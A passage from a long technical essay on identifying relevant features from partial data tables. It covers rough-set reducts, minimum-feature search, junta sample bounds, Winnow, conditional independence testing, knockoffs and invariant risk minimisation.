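|---|---|
| 011 and 000 | x2, x3 |
| 011 and 110 | x1, x3 |
| 101 and 000 | x1, x3 |
| 101 and 110 | x2, x3 |

A reduct needs at least one feature from every line. Written as a formula, the requirement is

(x2 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x3) = x3 OR (x1 AND x2).

The prime implicants of this formula are the reducts, so the four-row table has two, {x3} and {x1, x2}. They share no feature, so the core is empty. Restoring 001 with label 0 adds two lines, because 001 differs from 011 only in x2 and from 101 only in x1. The formula then reduces to x1 AND x2, so {x1, x2} is the only reduct and therefore the core.

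If two rows with different labels differ only in feature i, every sufficient set must contain i. If no such pair exists, the other features together are sufficient, so some reduct leaves i out. In a noise-free table of binary features, the core is therefore the set of features that have such a pair, which is also the set of strongly relevant features. Rough set theorists and machine learning researchers had each defined this same set, the features that a partial table can prove relevant.

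| | Four-row table | Five-row table | Complete table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Completions that ignore x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Core (strongly relevant features) | none | x1, x2 | x1, x2 |
| Weakly relevant, rows equally common | x1, x2, x3 | x3 | none |
| Reducts | {x3} and {x1, x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1, x2} |

New rows can add features to the core but never remove one. A new row can, however, stop a set from being a reduct, as happened with {x3}. A feature that belongs to no reduct may still affect the target. Nguyen and Nguyen, in *On elimination of redundant attributes in decision tables*, call a feature "redundant" if it occurs in no reduct. In the five-row table, x3 is redundant in this sense, but seven of the eight completions depend on it.

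Machine learning researchers took up the search because irrelevant columns were making their learners perform worse. In *Learning with Many Irrelevant Features*, Almuallim and Dietterich (1991) presented FOCUS, an algorithm that examines sets of features and keeps the smallest sufficient one. They named this preference the MIN-FEATURES bias. On the four-row table, FOCUS doesn't need to search beyond single features, because {x3} is sufficient. The MIN-FEATURES bias is at least an explicit rule. A neural network trained on the same rows also ends up with one completion, but finding out which one takes an experiment.

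### The cost of the search

Checking whether one set is sufficient is easy because it only requires comparing rows, but finding the smallest sufficient set is hard because there are so many sets. With 6,000 genes, there are about 36 billion sets of three, and a search has to rule out all of them to show that the smallest sufficient set has at least four genes.

There is probably no fast method that finds the smallest sufficient set for every table. Chen, Hong and Wang (1997), in *The Minimum Feature Subset Selection Problem*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the table's size would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rough sets and Boolean reasoning*, report the same result for the smallest reduct, and add that the number of reducts can grow exponentially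 with the number of features, so even listing them may be impractical. In practice people use heuristics that usually find a small reduct but don't guarantee the smallest.

Finding the core takes much less computation than choosing among the explanations that the table leaves open, because it only requires looking for pairs of rows that differ in one feature. An analyst can therefore find everything a noise-free table proves about individual features fairly quickly.

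### Preferring the fewest features

The MIN-FEATURES rule selects x3 in the four-row table, which gives model B from the opening section. Model B is wrong on every missing row, even though the search applied the rule correctly.

John and colleagues describe a medical version. A table of patients contains enough information for a correct diagnosis, along with each patient's social security number. Each number is unique, so no two patients with different diagnoses share one, which makes the number alone a sufficient set. FOCUS selects it and discards the symptoms. A classifier trained only on these numbers has no basis for diagnosing a new patient, whose number is not in the table.

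Splitting the social security number into binary columns reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. John and colleagues note that the number is still selected over the other features if a diagnosis needs more of them than the number needs columns. Nine digits fit into 30 binary columns, so the diagnosis would have to need more than 30 other features. An analyst would probably notice and delete a social security number, but a hospital marker on an X-ray, or a gene that happens to separate 40 patients, is harder to spot.

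Pawlak and Skowron give a small teaching example that has this problem, though they use it only to show the calculation. It lists three cars by speed, colour and humidity, and records whether each was dangerous. The dangerous car was fast and blue, and the other two were of medium speed, one green and one yellow. The reducts are {Speed} and {Colour}. Each has one feature, so the rule of fewest features can't decide between them. Most people would choose speed, because they know something about cars that is not in the table.

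A preference for short formulas is a different rule, and it can give a different answer. In the five-row table FOCUS selects {x1, x2}, and all four combinations of those two features are present, so the result is x1 XOR x2, the correct target. A designer who measures length by AND terms joined by OR finds a four-way tie. Two terms of two features each are necessary, and these all fit:

- (NOT x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x2)
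- (x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x3)
- (NOT x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3)
- (x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND NOT x2)

Only the first ignores x3. If the designer could use an XOR gate and counted it as a single operation, the first would be the simplest. Which one is simplest therefore depends on what the designer chooses to count.

A learner also does not always do best with a sufficient set. In *Useful Feature Subsets and Rough Set Reducts*, Kohavi and Frasca used a classifier that looks up a new row in the training table and returns the most common label if it finds no match. On a table of tic-tac-toe positions, the classifier did best without two of the nine squares, even though dropping them made some positions with different labels identical. Each square has three possible states, so dropping two cut the number of possible rows by a factor of nine, while the number of distinct training rows fell by less.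 The smaller table had fewer missing rows, which more than made up for the conflicts. Kohavi and John give an example with no missing rows. The target is (X1 AND X2) OR X3, and the learner can output only a single AND term. Its best choice is X3 alone, which is right on seven of the eight rows, although X1 and X2 are both strongly relevant.

### Assumptions that would justify a choice

The rule of fewest features is correct if the target depends on at most k features and the table contains every combination of values for every set of 2k features (or is complete, if it has fewer than 2k features). To prove this, let R be the set of relevant features and S any sufficient set that is no larger. Together they contain at most 2k features, so the table contains every combination of their values. A function of S that fits all those combinations must equal the target, so S must contain every feature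 in R. Since S is no larger than R, the two sets are the same.

The four-row table does not meet this condition. It contains every combination of any two features, but {x1, x2} and its rival {x3} have three features between them, and half of the eight combinations are missing. Adding the row 001 eliminates the rival even though three combinations are still missing, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can be checked in a real dataset when k is small. This check does not show that the target depends on at most k features, which only a complete table can establish.

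Someone who knows which columns are suspicious can use that in the search. Crama and colleagues give each feature a penalty and look for the sufficient set with the lowest total. Setting every penalty to 1 is the same as preferring the fewest features. In the four-row table, the search picks {x3} whenever x3 has a lower penalty than x1 and x2 together, so a penalty of 3 for x3 and 1 for each of the others makes it pick {x1, x2} instead. The penalties have to come from outside the table, because in these four rows x3 looks better than either of the features that matter.

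Another kind of restriction limits the direction in which features act. Crama and colleagues call a function positive if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. For the patient with headaches, this means that no food ever prevents a headache. On day 1 he ate foods 2, 4, 6 and 7 and had a headache. On day 4 he ate foods 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and had none. If food 7 were irrelevant, foods 2, 4 and 6 would have been enough to cause the headache on day 1, and adding foods 1 and 8 on day 4 could not have prevented it. So food 7 is relevant. Comparing day 4 with day 5, when he had a headache after foods 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, proves the same for food 5. Neither conclusion follows without the assumption, which therefore rules out both of the smallest supporting sets, {5, 8} and {6, 7}.

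On the running example, the same assumption, that the target is positive, leads to a false conclusion. The four-row table has exactly two positive completions, y = x3 and y = x3 AND (x1 OR x2), and both depend on x3. An analyst who makes this assumption will conclude, by a valid argument from four correct rows, that x3 is relevant. The actual target, x1 XOR x2, does not depend on x3. It is not positive, because changing x1 from 0 to 1 lowers the label when x2 is 1. Adding the row 001 would not reveal the mistake, since y = x3 AND (x1 OR x2) also fits it. Adding the row 010 would, because its label is 1 and 110 is already in the table with label 0.

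## Results on random samples: how many rows, how much computation, how much noise

A few hundred uniformly random rows are usually enough to identify a target that depends on at most three of 100 binary features, even though the table is missing almost all of the 2^100 possible rows. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features from 100, and 256 functions of any three, so the rows only have to rule out the wrong candidates among at most 41.4 million.

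### Rows needed to identify a junta

Suppose the target f is a k-junta and rows arrive uniformly at random. Any other k-junta g disagrees with f on at least 1/2^k of all possible rows, for one of two reasons:

- If f and g depend on the same features, they give different labels to at least one combination of those features' values. That combination covers at least 1/2^k of all rows.
- Otherwise, one function depends on a feature that the other ignores. Say f depends on feature i and g does not. For some combination of values of f's other features, of which there are at most k − 1, flipping feature i changes the label that f gives. That combination covers at least 1/2^(k−1) of all rows, in pairs that differ only in feature i. In each pair f gives two different labels and g gives the same label twice, so they disagree on one of the two rows.

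A k-junta that is wrong on fewer than 1/2^k of all rows is the target itself, so it depends on exactly the right features.

The probability that m random rows all fail to contradict g is at most (1 − 1/2^k)^m, which is at most e^(−m/2^k). Adding this up over all C(n, k) × 2^(2^k) candidates gives what learning theorists call a finite-class bound. The chance that any wrong k-junta fits all the rows is at most δ if

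m ≥ 2^k × ( ln C(n, k) + 2^k ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ).

For k = 3, 95% confidence and 100 features, this is 8 × (12.0 + 5.5 + 3.0), or about 165 rows. For 10,000 features it is about 275. Multiplying the number of features by 100 adds only 110 rows because the row count grows with the logarithm of the number of features. With 100 features, any method needs more than 17 rows to tell all the possible functions apart, because there are 161,700 ways to XOR three features and the labels of 17 rows can form only 131,072 patterns.

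The bound depends on the rows being spread evenly. If only the rows of the opening section's four-row table occur, no amount of data contradicts y = x3. If the other four combinations occur but make up only 1% of the data, y = x3 still fits every row in a sample of 165 with probability 0.99^165, or 19%.

The target also has to be a 3-junta. Suppose the label is x1 XOR x2 XOR x3, except that it flips when ten other features are all 1, which happens in one row out of 1,024. The three-feature XOR fits 165 random rows with probability 85%, and an analyst who trusts the assumption will then wrongly declare the ten features irrelevant. Larger violations are usually detectable. If the target differs from every 3-junta on at least an eighth of all rows, the probability that any 3-junta fits the sample is at most 5%, by the same calculation.

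### Learners that cope with many irrelevant features

The bound concerns what the rows determine, and a particular learner may need many more rows. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies learners that predict each row's label before seeing it. One of them, the halving algorithm, keeps every candidate function that fits the rows so far and predicts the label that most of them give. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, so if the algorithm starts with C candidates, it makes at most log2 C mistakes. For 3-juntas of 100 features, that is at most 25 mistakes, regardless of the rows or their order.

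A small number of mistakes does not show which features are relevant. If the halving algorithm only ever sees rows from the four-row table, it soon stops making mistakes, but x1 XOR x2 and x3 both remain on its list.

Keeping a list of 41 million functions is expensive, and Littlestone's main algorithm, Winnow, avoids it for simpler targets. Suppose the label is 1 when at least one of k particular features is 1 (an OR of k features). Winnow gives each of the n features a weight of 1 at the start. For each row it adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and predicts label 1 if the total exceeds n/2. It changes the weights only after a mistake:

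- If it predicted 0 and the label was 1, it doubles the weight of every feature that is 1 in that row.
- If it predicted 1 and the label was 0, it sets those weights to 0.

A relevant feature never loses its weight, because all the relevant features are 0 when the label is 0. Every doubling step doubles at least one relevant weight. No weight can exceed n, since a weight doubles only when the total was at most n/2. Each relevant weight can therefore double at most log2 n times, so with k relevant features there are at most k log2 n doubling steps. The weights sum to n at the start, each doubling step adds at most n/2, and each step that sets weights to 0 removes at least n/2, so there are at most two more removal steps than doubling steps. Adding the two kinds of step gives at most 2k log2 n + 2 mistakes. With three relevant features, the limit is 61 mistakes for a thousand features and 121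 for a million.

Littlestone compares this with the perceptron, an older algorithm that adds to its weights instead of multiplying them. Hampson and Volper experimented with one version of it and found that the number of mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

Winnow cannot learn XOR, because no weighted sum of x1 and x2 exceeds a threshold exactly when the two differ. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes an extension, Expanded-Winnow, that also gives weights to products of up to d features. Since x1 XOR x2 equals x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, d = 2 is enough for the running example. The number of mistakes still grows only with log n, but the time for each row grows as n^d.

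Many common learners lack this tolerance. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compared two versions of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for label 1. Both versions penalise large weights, one by the sum of their absolute values (L1) and the other by the sum of their squares (L2). Ng proved that with the L1 penalty, the number of rows needed to nearly match the best rule that uses a few features grows only as log n.

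The L2 version is rotationally invariant, meaning that its predictions stay the same if we treat each row as a point in space and rotate all the training and test points together. A rotation replaces the original columns with mixtures of them, so such a learner cannot favor a rule that uses one column over an equally good rule that uses a mixture. Ng proved that for every such learner there is at least one problem where the label depends only on whether a single feature exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs rows in proportion to n. In his experiment with one relevant feature and 100 training rows, the L1 version still made few errors with 1,000 features, while the L2 version's error approached 50%.

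Ng's list of rotationally invariant learners includes support vector machines with most kernels and neural networks trained by backpropagation, provided their initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. The list does not include decision trees that split on one feature at a time. The theorem describes the worst case, and it does not cover networks trained with optimisers such as Adam, which break the invariance by scaling the step for each weight separately. Tests that add uninformative columns to real tables give more direct evidence about current learners, and a later section covers them.

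A learner can reach high accuracy without leaving out irrelevant features. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (2012) gives conditions under which a model's error falls very quickly while the share of irrelevant features in the model approaches 100%. This can happen because the irrelevant features largely cancel out. Suppose 1,000 features each match the label 60% of the time, independently, and another 9,000 are coin flips. A majority vote of all 10,000 is right about 98% of the time, even though 90% of the features are irrelevant.

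### Computation

Even when a table determines which features are relevant, there may not be a quick way to find them. The search for sufficient sets checks every set of k features, which is about 17 trillion sets when k = 10 and there are 100 features.

For uniformly random rows, some methods are faster than trying every set of k features, but not fast enough to make large k practical. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) summarises three decades of work on the problem. Trying every set takes time that grows roughly as n^k. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio reduced this to about n^(0.7k), and Gregory Valiant reduced it to about n^(0.6k). With 10,000 features and k = 10, ignoring other factors, Valiant's method reduces 10^40 steps to 10^24.

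One way to achieve such savings is to compare columns. If y = x1 XOR x2, then the column x1 XOR y is identical to the column x2. To find an XOR of k features, an algorithm can XOR together each set of k/2 features to make a column, make a second version of each column by XORing it with the label, and look for a match. Comparing all pairs of about n^(k/2) columns would again take n^k steps, but fast matrix multiplication can find one unusually similar pair without comparing them all. *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (Nanashima, 2019) uses this approach for features with more than two values, such as the four letters of DNA, and takes about n^(0.8k) steps.

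Researchers have disagreed about whether a much faster method could exist. Nanashima wrote that nobody had a convincing argument against such a method for uniform rows. Chandrasekaran and Klivans see strong evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. That evidence comes from cryptography and from proofs about statistical-query learners.

A statistical-query learner uses averages, not individual rows. It requests an average, such as how often the label is 1 when x1 and x5 are both 1, and receives the answer to within some tolerance. Many practical methods work largely this way, including decision trees, which choose their splits from averages.

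Parities, which are XORs of sets of features, are hard for these learners because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all rows. If 0 and 1 are written as +1 and −1, the squares of a query's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. So with a tolerance of 0.01, at most 10,000 parities can give an answer distinguishable from the one coin-flip labels would give. When the learner gets the coin-flip answer, it can rule out only those 10,000. There are 17 trillion parities of ten features out of 100, so in the worst case the learner needs about 1.7 billion queries.

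A learner that uses whole rows can solve the same problem easily if no label is wrong. Each row is then a linear equation about which features belong to the XOR, and a little over 100 rows usually have only one solution. Solving the equations means adding many of them together, so a few wrong labels spoil the result. Nanashima notes that cryptographers rely on a closely related noisy problem being hard to solve.

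The hardness also depends on the rows being perfectly uniform. If x2 is 1 in 60% of rows and independent of x1, the label x1 XOR x2 is 1 in 60% of the rows where x1 is 0 and in 40% of those where x1 is 1. So x1 alone is associated with the label, and a few hundred rows are enough to detect this association. If all the features are independent, an irrelevant feature still has no association with the label. Kalai and Teng proved that small random shifts in the frequencies of independent features almost always make this kind of search fast.

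Real features are rarely independent, so an irrelevant one can be associated with the label through a relevant one. Chandrasekaran and Klivans address this for Markov random fields, distributions described by a network in which each feature is independent of the rest given its neighbours. Their algorithm groups the rows by the values of a feature's neighbours and measures the association between the feature and the label within each group. The true association is zero in every group if the feature is irrelevant, and they prove that it is very likely to exceed a certain size in at least one group if the feature is relevant. The algorithm keeps the features whose measured association passes a threshold, then fills in a complete table for those features alone.

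The proof requires each feature to have few neighbours, and the frequencies to include a small random shift. Every feature must also be able to take either value whatever the others are, which rules out copied features and the four-row table, where x1 and x2 determine x3. Under these conditions, the running time grows as a fixed power of n, even when the number of relevant features grows as log n. However, the guaranteed association is tiny. With two relevant features, typical settings of the other quantities and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2 × 10^−11, and detecting an association that small would take more rows than anyone could collect. Actual associations may be far larger, but the theorem mainly shows how the running time grows with n.

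### Influence from neighbouring rows

MACCHIATO, the algorithm that Ghoukasian and Kratsios published in September 2026, estimates influence from pairs of training rows that differ in one feature. If there are no such pairs, it sets the estimate to zero. Ghoukasian and Kratsios stress that this zero is a convention and not evidence that the feature has no influence.

With n features, two random rows differ only in a given feature with probability 1/2^n. A hundred thousand rows form about five billion pairs, but with 30 features, only about five of those pairs differ only in a given feature. Three experiments with MACCHIATO show the effect of this scarcity. Each used 4,000 rows and random targets with eight relevant features, and limited MACCHIATO to six features at a time.

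| Features | Expected pairs for each feature | Accuracy of MACCHIATO | Accuracy of Espresso with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 244 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 76.3% | 100% |
| 23 | 0.95 | 60.7% | 100% |

With 23 features, a given feature has no pairs about 39% of the time, so the algorithm typically assigns zero influence to three of the eight relevant features. The 4,000 rows did contain enough information, because Espresso recovered the target from them. Espresso took 578 seconds on average, compared with about one second for MACCHIATO.

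The theorem about these influence estimates assumes better data than a partial table provides. The investigator draws a random row and a random feature, then sees the labels of the row and of the same row with that feature flipped, which amounts to making membership queries. The number of pairs needed for a k-junta grows with 2^k and only slightly faster than n. A second theorem, about accuracy, assumes that every influence estimate is close to the truth and that the selected features' influences are clearly separated from the rest. It also assumes fresh rows at every stage, whereas the practical algorithm reuses them.

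### Chance association in small samples

With few rows and many features, some irrelevant features match the labels by chance. A coin-flip feature matches ten labels with probability 1/1,024, so among 10,000 such features about ten match all ten labels, and about ten more are the exact opposite. If one relevant feature determines the label, the table gives no way to tell it from the features that match by chance. With 18 rows, the expected number of chance matches falls below 0.04.

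Ruling out partial matches that arise by chance takes more rows than ruling out perfect ones. In a gene study of 100 patients, the size that Guyon and Elisseeff describe, if 6,000 genes had values set by coin flips, we would expect about one of them to match at least 68 of the labels. A gene with a real but modest effect could easily match fewer.

When one label is rare, the number of rows with that label can matter more than the size of the table. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) calculate that a coin-flip feature takes the same value in all n rows of the rarer class with probability 2^(1−n). With ten such rows and 10,000 features, about twenty features would be constant across the class by chance. Extra rows of the common class help, because each of those features will take its rare-class value in about half of them and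 so predict the label poorly. Extra rows help less with a feature that is rarely present in the common class, such as a copyright tag on a photograph.

Hackstein and Bender also trained classifiers on medical images from different hospitals. They used 100 images of the rarer class and took 90% of them from one hospital, which supplied only 10% of the common class. Average accuracy across the four combinations of class and hospital was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose as they added images of the common class, then fell when that class was 30 times larger. They attribute the fall to the imbalance itself disrupting training. Because they created the association between class and hospital deliberately, the experiment shows how extra rows affect a shortcut, but not how often one arises by chance.

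### Wrong labels

If some labels are wrong, even the true target will fail to fit every row. The learner can instead choose the k-junta that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A wrong k-junta g can do as well as the target only if at least half of the labels are wrong on the rows where the two functions disagree. A standard calculation (the Chernoff bound) shows that the finite-class bound still holds if we divide the number of rows by

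1 − 2√(η(1 − η)).

For three relevant features out of 100, at 95% confidence, this gives:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Sufficient number of rows |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 165 |
| 10% | about 410 |
| 25% | about 1,230 |
| 40% | about 8,130 |

Collecting more rows mostly solves the problem of moderate random noise, although finding the best k-junta may still require trying every set of features. It does not solve the problem of errors that depend on the features. If annotators mislabel 5% of the images from one scanner and 20% of those from another, the recorded labels depend on the scanner even though the target does not, and more data of the same kind will only make that dependence clearer.

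### Conditional independence and continuous features

When the same row can have different labels, statisticians describe irrelevance as conditional independence, meaning that a feature X_i adds no information about the label once all the other features, S, are known. This is the opposite of the fourth definition that John and colleagues compared. In the scanner example, the scanner is relevant under this definition because the definition concerns the recorded labels.

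With a few binary features, an analyst can easily test whether X_i is irrelevant given S by grouping rows that agree on S and checking whether, within each group, the label is as common when X_i is 1 as when it is 0. This fails with continuous features because no two patients have exactly the same blood pressure, weight and temperature, so each group contains a single row.

The analyst could group similar values instead, but this can make an irrelevant feature look relevant. Suppose x2 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the label is 1 when x2 exceeds 0.55, and x3 is 1 when x2 exceeds 0.52. Once x2 is known, x3 adds no information about the label. Yet among rows with x2 between 0.5 and 0.6, the label is never 1 when x3 is 0, and is 1 in five-eighths of rows when x3 is 1. Narrower groups would reduce the problem here, but they contain fewer rows, and the problem would return if the label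 varied more finely with x2.

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters proved that no test fully avoids this difficulty when the variables have a continuous joint distribution. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which dependence exists, whatever the sample size. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

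The argument starts from a distribution where x3 adds information about the label, given x2. We can change x2 very slightly so that digits far beyond the decimal point encode x3. The exact value of x2 then determines x3, so x3 adds nothing and conditional independence holds. But the new data look almost the same as the old, and no test can check every way of hiding x3 in the digits. A test that rarely raises a false alarm on the altered data must therefore rarely detect the dependence in the original.

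Useful tests have to assume that such cases do not occur. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which predicts both X_i and the label from the other features, multiplies the two prediction errors in each row, and tests whether the products average to zero. It controls false alarms if both sets of predictions are accurate enough, so the analyst has to judge whether the relationships are smooth or simple enough for the chosen prediction method.

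The measure can also miss real dependence. In the running example with all eight rows equally common, the best predictions of x1 and the label from x2 and x3 are both ½. The product of the errors is +¼ when x2 is 0 and −¼ when x2 is 1. These products average to zero, so the test has no power to detect x1, even though x1 determines the label once x2 is known.

### Knockoffs and copied features

Model-X knockoffs assume instead that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features, but the analyst needs to know nothing about how the label depends on them. For each feature, the analyst generates an artificial column, its knockoff, without looking at the labels. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs unchanged. If the features are independent coin flips, for example, the knockoffs can be new independent coin flips.

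The analyst then trains a model on the real and artificial columns together and subtracts each knockoff's importance score from the score of the original. For an irrelevant feature, a nonzero difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. To keep the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected below 10%, the analyst chooses the lowest threshold t at which

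(1 + number of differences ≤ −t) / (number of differences ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

If 50 features reach +t and four reach −t, the ratio is 5/50 and the analyst can select the 50. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any reasonable importance score. It doesn't conflict with Shah and Peters's theorem, because someone who knows the features' distribution knows whether x2 has x3 hidden in its digits. In practice the analyst usually has to estimate that distribution, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

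The guarantee covers only the selected features and does not imply that the others are irrelevant. Because of the 1 in the formula, a 10% limit means that the method selects either at least ten features or none. If only two features are relevant to the target, it will often select none, however strong their effects are.

Neither approach helps when one feature copies another. Suppose the label is x1, and x3 always equals x1. As with Turney's copied column, neither feature adds anything once the other is known, so both count as conditionally independent of the label, and the same would be true if the label were x3. Knockoffs give no more information, because the knockoff of x1 has to match x3 in every row, as x1 does. The knockoff is therefore identical to x1, and any score that treats identical columns alike gives a difference of zero between them.

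When one feature is a near-copy of another, only the rows where they differ can show which one the label follows. If x3 differs from x1 in one row out of a thousand, a table of 5,000 rows contains about five such rows, and a few wrong labels among them could reverse the answer. Data from a second hospital, where the two features differ more often, could help more than many more rows from the first.

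## Results on data from several environments

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, within which the association between features and label is fixed. If the target function is the same in every environment, a core feature should predict the label the same way in each. A spurious feature's association with the label often differs between environments because it depends on how the data were produced. For example, a metal marker on an X-ray predicts pneumonia at a hospital that uses it mainly for very ill patients, but not at one that puts it on every film. Comparing environments can therefore show that a feature is spurious.

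### Two hospitals, apart and pooled

Suppose hospitals A and B both record a core feature c and a spurious feature s, and the two labels are equally common at each. Some recorded labels are wrong, so c disagrees with the label in 20% of rows at both hospitals. The feature s disagrees with it in 10% of rows at A and 30% at B. If c and s are independent given the label, a thousand rows contain on average:

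| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both c and s match the label | 720 | 560 | 640 |
| Only s matches | 180 | 140 | 160 |
| Only c matches | 80 | 240 | 160 |
| Neither matches | 20 | 60 | 40 |

If we keep the hospitals separate, 100 rows from each are usually enough to show that s is unstable, because the gap of 20 percentage points is more than three times its standard error. If we pool them, both features disagree with the label in 20% of rows, and swapping c and s leaves the last column unchanged. The pooled rows would look the same if s were the core feature and c were the one that disagreed in 10% and 30% of rows. No method can tell from the pooled rows alone which feature is core, however many rows there are. At a third hospital where s disagrees with the label in 90% of rows, a rule that follows c is still right 80% of the time, while one that follows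 s is right 10% of the time.

This example depends on the wrong labels. If every label is correct, any function that fits all the rows predicts perfectly at both hospitals, so a test for stability across hospitals cannot rule it out. If both hospitals have only the opening section's four-row table, for example, y = x3 and y = x1 XOR x2 both remain possible. A second hospital helps only if it supplies a missing row, such as 001, and that row would help just as much if nobody had recorded which hospital it came from.

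### Invariant risk minimisation

People who train classifiers usually shuffle data from different sources together. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out that this discards information about which associations are stable. They propose keeping the environments separate and looking for associations that hold in all of them.

In their main example, X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect of it:

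Y = X1 + noise, X2 = Y + noise.

X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X2 always has variance 1. A regression on both features gives X1 and X2 weights of 0.09 and 0.91 when the variance is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that relies almost entirely on X2, although changing X2 would not change Y. A regression on X1 alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments.

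For more complicated data, the method learns a representation Φ, which turns a row into one or more new features, and a classifier w that predicts the label from them. Φ is acceptable if a single w is optimal in every environment at once. For common measures of error, this means that

E[Y given Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment where h occurs.

Write R^e for the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses Φ and w to

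minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal for Φ in every environment e.

This is hard to compute because every choice of Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a single number fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

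If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

To apply this to hospitals A and B, we write labels and features as −1 and +1 and use squared error. For the prediction a·c, the slope is 2a(a − 0.6) at both hospitals, so a = 0.6 makes the penalty zero. For the prediction b·s, the slope is 2b(b − 0.8) at A and 2b(b − 0.4) at B, and only b = 0 makes both zero. The penalty can therefore distinguish c from s, but λ has to be large. Ordinary training on the pooled rows gives both features a weight of 0.44. The total error over the two hospitals is then 0.94, compared with 1.28 for 0.6·c. Because the penalty for using both features is only 0.014, 0.6·c has the lower total of error plus λ times penalty only when λ exceeds about 25. At any finite λ, the best predictor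 still gives s some weight, because a very small weight reduces the error by more than it raises the penalty term.

The environments also have to differ in ways that leave the core features stable. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting the rows by an arbitrary variable can make the core features unstable too. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that environments may differ in almost anything except the average value of the label given its direct causes. For linear models with d observed features, they prove that if the training environments are numerous and varied enough, a representation that passes the test on them will pass it in every environment. The number required is roughly d − r + d/r, where r is the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. They consider this requirement pessimistic because three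 environments were enough in their simulations with 20 features. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear representations.

### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when the method finds the best predictor that uses only core features. In their model, all features follow normal distributions whose means depend on the label, and only the means of the spurious features vary between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the method itself.

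When the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM's optimum is the best core-only predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. To see why, suppose the label is −1 or +1, and two spurious measurements vary independently around their means with a standard deviation of 1. At hospital A the means are 1 and 2 times the label, and at hospital B they are 2 and 1 times the label. Each measurement's relationship to the label differs between the hospitals, but their sum has a mean of 3 times the label at both, so the sum passes the test. A third hospital where both means equal the label would show that the sum is also unstable, because its mean there would be only 2 times the label. Image data can have thousands of spurious features, but few datasets come from that many environments.

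With too few environments, the optimum may depend heavily on spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best core-only predictor in every training environment where the spurious features are informative enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear result concerns a predictor that uses only core features near the training data and all features everywhere else. With many spurious features, almost every training example lies in the region where the predictor ignores them. For 1,000 spurious features, the bound on the share of training examples outside this region can be as small as e^(−125), so no realistic sample would contain one, and the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every example lies outside the region, and the predictor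 behaves as if IRM had never been applied. If the spurious associations are also strongly reversed there, it can be wrong on about 97.5% of examples. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training a neural network would produce it. They extend their results to several other methods that penalise differences between environments.

### When nobody recorded the environments

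Many datasets have no column for the environment, so some methods try to infer it from the features and labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any pooled distribution with spurious features, another process produces the same distribution but has different core features. Unlike in the hospital example, the two features do not have to be equally predictive. In the paper's example, the first process has a core feature that disagrees with the label in 25% of rows and a spurious feature that disagrees in 20% of rows in one environment and 10% in the other. In the second process, the core feature disagrees in 15% of rows and the spurious one in 20% and 30%. When the environments are pooled, both processes give one feature that disagrees in 25% of rows and another that disagrees in 15%, and every combination of features and label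 has the same frequency under both.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one version digit shape was the core feature, and in the other colour was, but the pooled distribution of shape, colour and label was the same. In the test images, the spurious feature disagreed with the label 90% of the time. EIIL, a method that infers environments from the errors of an ordinary classifier, did well only when shape was core:

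| Method | Environments given | Test accuracy, shape core | Test accuracy, colour core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the core feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

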